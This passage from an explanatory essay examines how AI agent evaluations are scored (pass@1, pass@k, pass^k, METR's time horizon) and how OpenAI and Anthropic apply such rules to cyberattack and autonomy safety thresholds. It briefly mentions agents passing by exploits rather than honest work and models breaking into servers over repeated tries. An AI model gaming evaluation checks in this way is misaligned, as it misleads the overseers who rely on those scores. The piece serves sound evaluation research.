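The same cards use other scoring rules for cybersecurity, and OpenAI explains one of them. It scores CVE-Bench, a set of website vulnerabilities that OpenAI's experts consider fairly simple, with pass@1 over three runs to measure consistency, since an attacker who makes many noisy failed attempts is easier to detect. The company adds that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with the large-scale operations that define High capability.

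For hacking puzzles written for professionals, OpenAI makes 16 runs per puzzle and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", but it is unclear what that phrase means. Under the standard formula, a puzzle solved in one of 16 runs has a pass@12 of 75%. If OpenAI instead picks the 12 best runs, the same puzzle scores 100%, which makes the score equivalent to pass@16.

The most lenient rule applies to simulated attacks on computer networks, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds in 10% of trials would pass a scenario 81% of the time. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as a step down from GPT-5.3-Codex because it passed 11 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. But a model that succeeds in 5% of trials would fail a scenario 44% of the time, so the one-scenario difference may be due to chance.

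SRE-Bench, a test added for GPT-6 Astra, shows the effect of retries on two current models. In each of its 262 tasks, the model must work out how a compiled program functions without seeing its source code. A task counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. OpenAI reports a pass@4 of 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, gives their first-attempt scores as 88.0% and 55.9%.

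Three more attempts therefore add 11 points for Astra and 13 for Sol. Astra had only 12 points left to gain, so the extra attempts eliminate 93% of its first-attempt failures, compared with 29% of Sol's. Most of Sol's first-attempt failures were on tasks it failed all four times.

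## Which scoring rule fits a question about an unsupervised agent

OpenAI scores software repairs by the average attempt, but it counts a simulated network attack as a success if any of 16 attempts works. Both rules can be right. A company usually installs one repair, while an attacker can keep trying until something works. An evaluator can choose a rule by asking four questions about the job that the agent would do with nobody checking its work:

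1. Can the agent tell success from failure by itself? It can if it has a compiler, a speed measurement or a set of tests that it would also have on the job. Hidden tests don't count.
2. Can it try again after failing? It can rewrite a program in its own copy of the code, but it can't take back an email.
3. How many copies or tries will there be? The limit may be a budget, a deadline or the number of copies that someone is able to run.
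4. Does one success suffice, or must every step succeed?

If every step must succeed, the evaluator multiplies the steps' success rates. If one success is enough, extra attempts help only when the agent can recognise a failure and try again. In that case the right score is pass@k, with *k* set to the number of tries available; otherwise it is pass@1.

| Situation | Rule | Example | Chance of success |
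|---|---|---|---|
| One irreversible try | pass@1 | 70% per attempt | 70% |
| Retries with a reliable check the agent can run | pass@k at the affordable *k* | 30% per attempt, 5 attempts | 83% |
| One success enough among many independent tries | pass@k, with *k* the number of tries | 1% per try, 100 tries | 63% |
| Every step must succeed, with no recovery | Product of the steps' success rates | 95% per step, 20 steps | 36% |

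### One irreversible try

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database and delete the old one. In tests on copies of the data, it succeeds 70% of the time. Its pass@10 is almost 100%, but the agent gets only one attempt on the real records, so its chance of success is 70%.

The company could let the agent rehearse on a copy of the system first. If rehearsals reliably expose mistakes, the agent can retry until one succeeds, so pass@1 understates its chance of success on the real job. The evaluator therefore has to find out whether the agent will have such a copy.

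Pass@1 also treats all failures alike, so an agent that stops and reports a problem scores the same as one that destroys the records. For irreversible work, the evaluator should count harmful failures separately.

### Retries with a reliable check

An agent that has to make a program run twice as fast can check its own work by timing the new version and comparing its outputs with those of the old one. If each attempt costs $4 and the budget is $20, the agent can afford five attempts. If it succeeds on 30% of attempts, its chance of succeeding within five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. It stops as soon as it succeeds, so it makes 2.8 attempts on average and spends about $11.

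If the agent had the same 30% chance on every job, each additional success would cost about $13, however many attempts had already failed. When some jobs are harder than others, the cost per additional success rises, because the jobs still unsolved after several attempts are mostly ones the agent rarely solves. The affordable *k* therefore depends on what a solution is worth as well as on the budget.

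All this requires a reliable check. If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts can raise the share of right answers only up to a limit.

### Many tries with a small chance each

An agent with a 1% chance of breaking into a server on each attempt will usually look harmless in a small test, because 16 attempts produce no success 85% of the time. But 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 give a 95% chance.

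Fresh attempts at the same task by the same model are roughly independent. The 63% becomes unreliable when an evaluator takes an average success rate from a benchmark and applies it to a new target. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so on some targets they may all fail every time. An average of 1% fits all of these situations:

| Success rate per try | Average chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
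|---|---|
| 1% on every target | 63% |
| 2% on half the targets, 0% on the rest | 43% |
| 10% on one target in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% |
| 100% on one target in 100, 0% on the rest | 1% |

Using different models would help only to the extent that their blind spots differ.

Failures can also end the campaign. If each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the agent out, the chance of success within 100 tries falls from 63% to 17%. Allowing 1,000 tries would hardly change this, because on each try the agent is about five times as likely to be detected as to succeed. OpenAI follows the same reasoning when it scores CVE-Bench by averaging three runs.

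### Long jobs in which every step must succeed

An agent that completes each step of a job 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 90% of such jobs, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

The evaluator needs the success rate of every step, because an average can hide a step that the agent can't do. An agent that always completes 19 of 20 steps and never completes the other averages 95% per step, but it never finishes the job.

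The result changes a great deal if the agent can recover from mistakes. The next table assumes that the agent can redo a step once if it notices a mistake, and that the second attempt also has a 95% chance of success.

| Share of mistakes the agent notices | Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

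If the agent notices 80% of its mistakes, unlimited retries would raise its chance of finishing only from 79% to 81%. Noticing a larger share of its mistakes would help much more than extra retries. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, and an agent that misread an instruction may misread it again. It also isn't safe to assume that an agent will notice a high share of its mistakes, because Desai and colleagues found inadequate checking in almost every failed run they examined.

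*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the customer service conversations of τ-bench partly to measure how errors accumulate from one turn to the next. Evaluators should test the whole job when they can, instead of multiplying the success rates of separate steps, because the pass@1 of the complete job already reflects the agent's mistakes and recoveries.

### Upper bound, average or consistency

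Choosing a scoring rule is harder when a report has to give one main score for many possible uses. One position is that a safety assessment should report the upper bound, because its purpose is to rule out danger. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous agent to people who will run it thousands of times, whereas a false alarm may only delay a product. Users may also find better prompts and scaffolds than the evaluator did. OpenAI's rule of one success in 16 attempts is close to this position.

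*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that people often interpret pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling. However, pass@k is a bound only for the chosen *k*, and an attacker could make far more attempts. At 95% confidence, an agent that fails all 16 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 17%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

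Critics can object that almost any model looks dangerous with enough attempts, partly because each attempt is another chance for a false pass. Evaluators can deal with false passes by reading the few runs that passed. They can also report the cost of the attempts with the score. A model that needs 10,000 attempts at $50 each to succeed once is a threat only when used by someone with $500,000 to spend.

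Another position is that evaluators should report the expected result of a single run. METR and Anthropic have both used averages of this kind to judge autonomy. Evaluators don't have to choose *k*, and they can estimate the average without bias even from one run per task. The average also measures what most users want to know, which is how likely the agent is to succeed if they run it once and use whatever it produces.

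The main objection to using an average is that an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks gets the same score as one that solves each task half the time. The results of the individual runs show the difference, so the evaluator should publish them too.

A third position is that the score should reward consistency, which Yao and colleagues measured with pass^k in τ-bench. When nobody checks an agent's work, even rare failures go uncaught and add up. An agent that makes database changes correctly 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of making 1,000 changes without an error.

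*CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, gives an older example. On its hardest level, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded on 22.2% of tasks in a single attempt and on 8.9% in all three attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only 1.1%. It could therefore do some tasks fairly dependably, though fewer than half as many as its single-attempt score might suggest.

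Pass^k falls towards zero as *k* grows for any agent that sometimes fails, so a critic could pick a *k* that makes almost any agent look bad. Evaluators can avoid this by setting *k* to the number of jobs the agent will do before a person checks its work. A more serious objection is that pass^k can hide danger. An agent that breaks into a server once in eight tries has a pass^8 of almost zero, but one break-in may be all an attacker needs. Evaluators should not use a low pass^k to rule out this kind of threat.

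Repeating an identical task may also overstate an agent's consistency. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so the wording of the conversation varies between trials while the request and the database stay the same. A coding benchmark usually gives the agent the same text every time. To learn whether an agent can handle the same bug when different users report it, the evaluator has to vary the wording of the report.

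Even Yao and colleagues compare agents by their average single-trial result by default, with pass^k as an additional measure. That seems best for an agent that works alone and isn't told whether its work is correct. A safety assessment should also report pass@k, with k set to the number of tries an attacker could make.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon applies the single-run rule to tasks of different lengths. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR now calculates it in four steps:

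1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Tasks without reliable times get estimates.
2. It gives the agent six independent runs at each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
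4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The agent doesn't get six chances to pass, because every run counts.

The curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon *h* and a slope *β* that controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a human expert time *t*:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

In a post from March 2026, METR gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

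horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Two invented agents with the same 50% horizon show how much the slope matters.

| Success rate | Horizon if *β* = 1 | Horizon if *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 1.5 seconds |

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knew the codebase would probably be faster.

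An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having even odds on each one. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

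With six runs per task, that pattern would give a pass@6 of about 67% and a pass^6 of about 33%. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, the figures would be about 98% and 2%. Extra attempts would therefore help much less than the 50% figure suggests. The agent would also be safer to trust on certain tasks than that figure suggests, if someone could identify those tasks beforehand.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

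A 50% or even an 80% success rate is too low for many unsupervised jobs. In a note on the limits of the time horizon, one of the main METR researchers behind the measure writes that some tasks, where mistakes are serious and hard to check for, are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. A time horizon measured at 99% success would be more useful for such work, but METR has several reasons for not reporting one.

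The tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. The note estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, compared with 228 in its entire current set. An agent with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of the 300, and if the tasks weren't diverse enough, they might not include the kind that makes it fail in real use.

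Faulty tasks would also affect a 99% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. Their similar growth is weak evidence, since METR derives both from the same two-parameter curve. The researcher acknowledges in the note that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate and calls it something of an afterthought.

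The longest horizons are uncertain even at a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated earlier results on a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the uncertainty interval for the later Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
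| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The expanded set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The shape of the curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts that failures on very easy tasks are extremely rare, so a few such failures make it less steep, which raises its predictions for long tasks. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

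*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested a more flexible curve on 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths were about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The long-term trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Forecasters can therefore rely on the trend, but a decision about releasing one model depends on that model's own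 horizon.

The newest measurements go well beyond 16 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) summarises the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Citing The Information, he reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. METR also asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them good enough to use, though one by Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

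Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, with the OpenAI data coming from *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Faisal, Naam put the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also converted comparable models' scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into estimated horizons on METR's scale. These were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

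Some of that gap may come from the threshold. If a fifth of the tasks that staff assign are impossible or too vague to complete, even an ideal agent can't do better than 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam addresses the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum. Still, METR's results point in the same direction as his. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of grading it with an algorithm.

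### Anthropic's coding thresholds and what replaced them

Anthropic averaged a model's scores over several runs to decide whether it had crossed a safety threshold. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its tests of autonomous AI research, alongside tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the threshold was 22.5 of 45 problems, and the model averaged 21.7 over ten trials.

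A gap of 0.8 problems may be due to chance. Suppose the model had results like GPT-5's near its horizon, solving each of about 15 of the 45 problems in half the trials and each of the others either always or never. The standard error of the average would be about 0.6 problems, so the model's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 20.5 to 22.9, a range that includes the threshold.

The choice of scoring rule would affect the score more than chance would. A model that solved 15 problems every time, another 15 half the time and the rest never would average 22.5. It would score 15 if Anthropic counted only the problems it solved reliably, and close to 30 if Anthropic also counted those it solved occasionally.

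Coding thresholds became less useful as models improved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers, so the overall risk from AI-automated research was very low.

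The survey has an advantage over the 45 bug repairs because the staff had presumably seen the model do long, messy work, including work that no hidden test could grade. But they were there to notice and correct its mistakes, which makes it harder for them to judge what it would do alone. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and they had all given the same answer, up to 17% of its staff could have disagreed. Nobody outside the company can recalculate the result under another scoring rule, because the staff's impressions don't include a number of attempts or a success rate.

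Anthropic has also compared new models with ones it has already assessed. Its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as no advance on the more capable Opus and Mythos models. It is sensible not to repeat a full assessment for a weaker model, but only if the assessment of the stronger ones was sound.

### What a report should state

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of how consistency declines as tasks get longer, mislabels GPT-4o's pass^8 of 25% on τ-bench retail tasks as "pass@8". Readers can catch the error only because the paper gives the pass@1 of 61% next to it, and pass@8 can never be lower than pass@1.

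A small table is enough to let readers recalculate the main scores. This one is for an invented agent that made six attempts at each of 100 tasks:

| Successful attempts out of six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 34 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 34 |

The standard formulas give a pass@1 of 50%, a pass@3 of 61.3% and a pass@6 of 66%. For consistency, they give a pass^3 of 38.7% and a pass^6 of 34%. Recalculating a score under other rules takes more information, so a full report should state:

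- the number of attempts and successes for each task, with the definition of each published metric in words and the value of *k*
- the outcome of every attempt, with separate labels for honest passes, exploits, wrong answers, technical faults and runs that reached a limit, so that readers can count exploits differently
- the tokens, time and money that each attempt used, so that readers can work out which *k* they could afford
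- the result of any check that the agent could run itself, next to the hidden-test result for the same attempt, so that readers can see how often the check accepted wrong answers
- every candidate answer's result and the one the system submitted, if it chose among several
- the steps that the agent completed in long jobs, and the mistakes that it noticed and repaired
- the number of failures that did damage, and the number in which the agent stopped and reported a problem
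- the human time for each task and whether someone measured or estimated it, so that readers can fit their own time horizon
- any safety threshold, the date when the evaluator set it, and the scoring rule that it assumes
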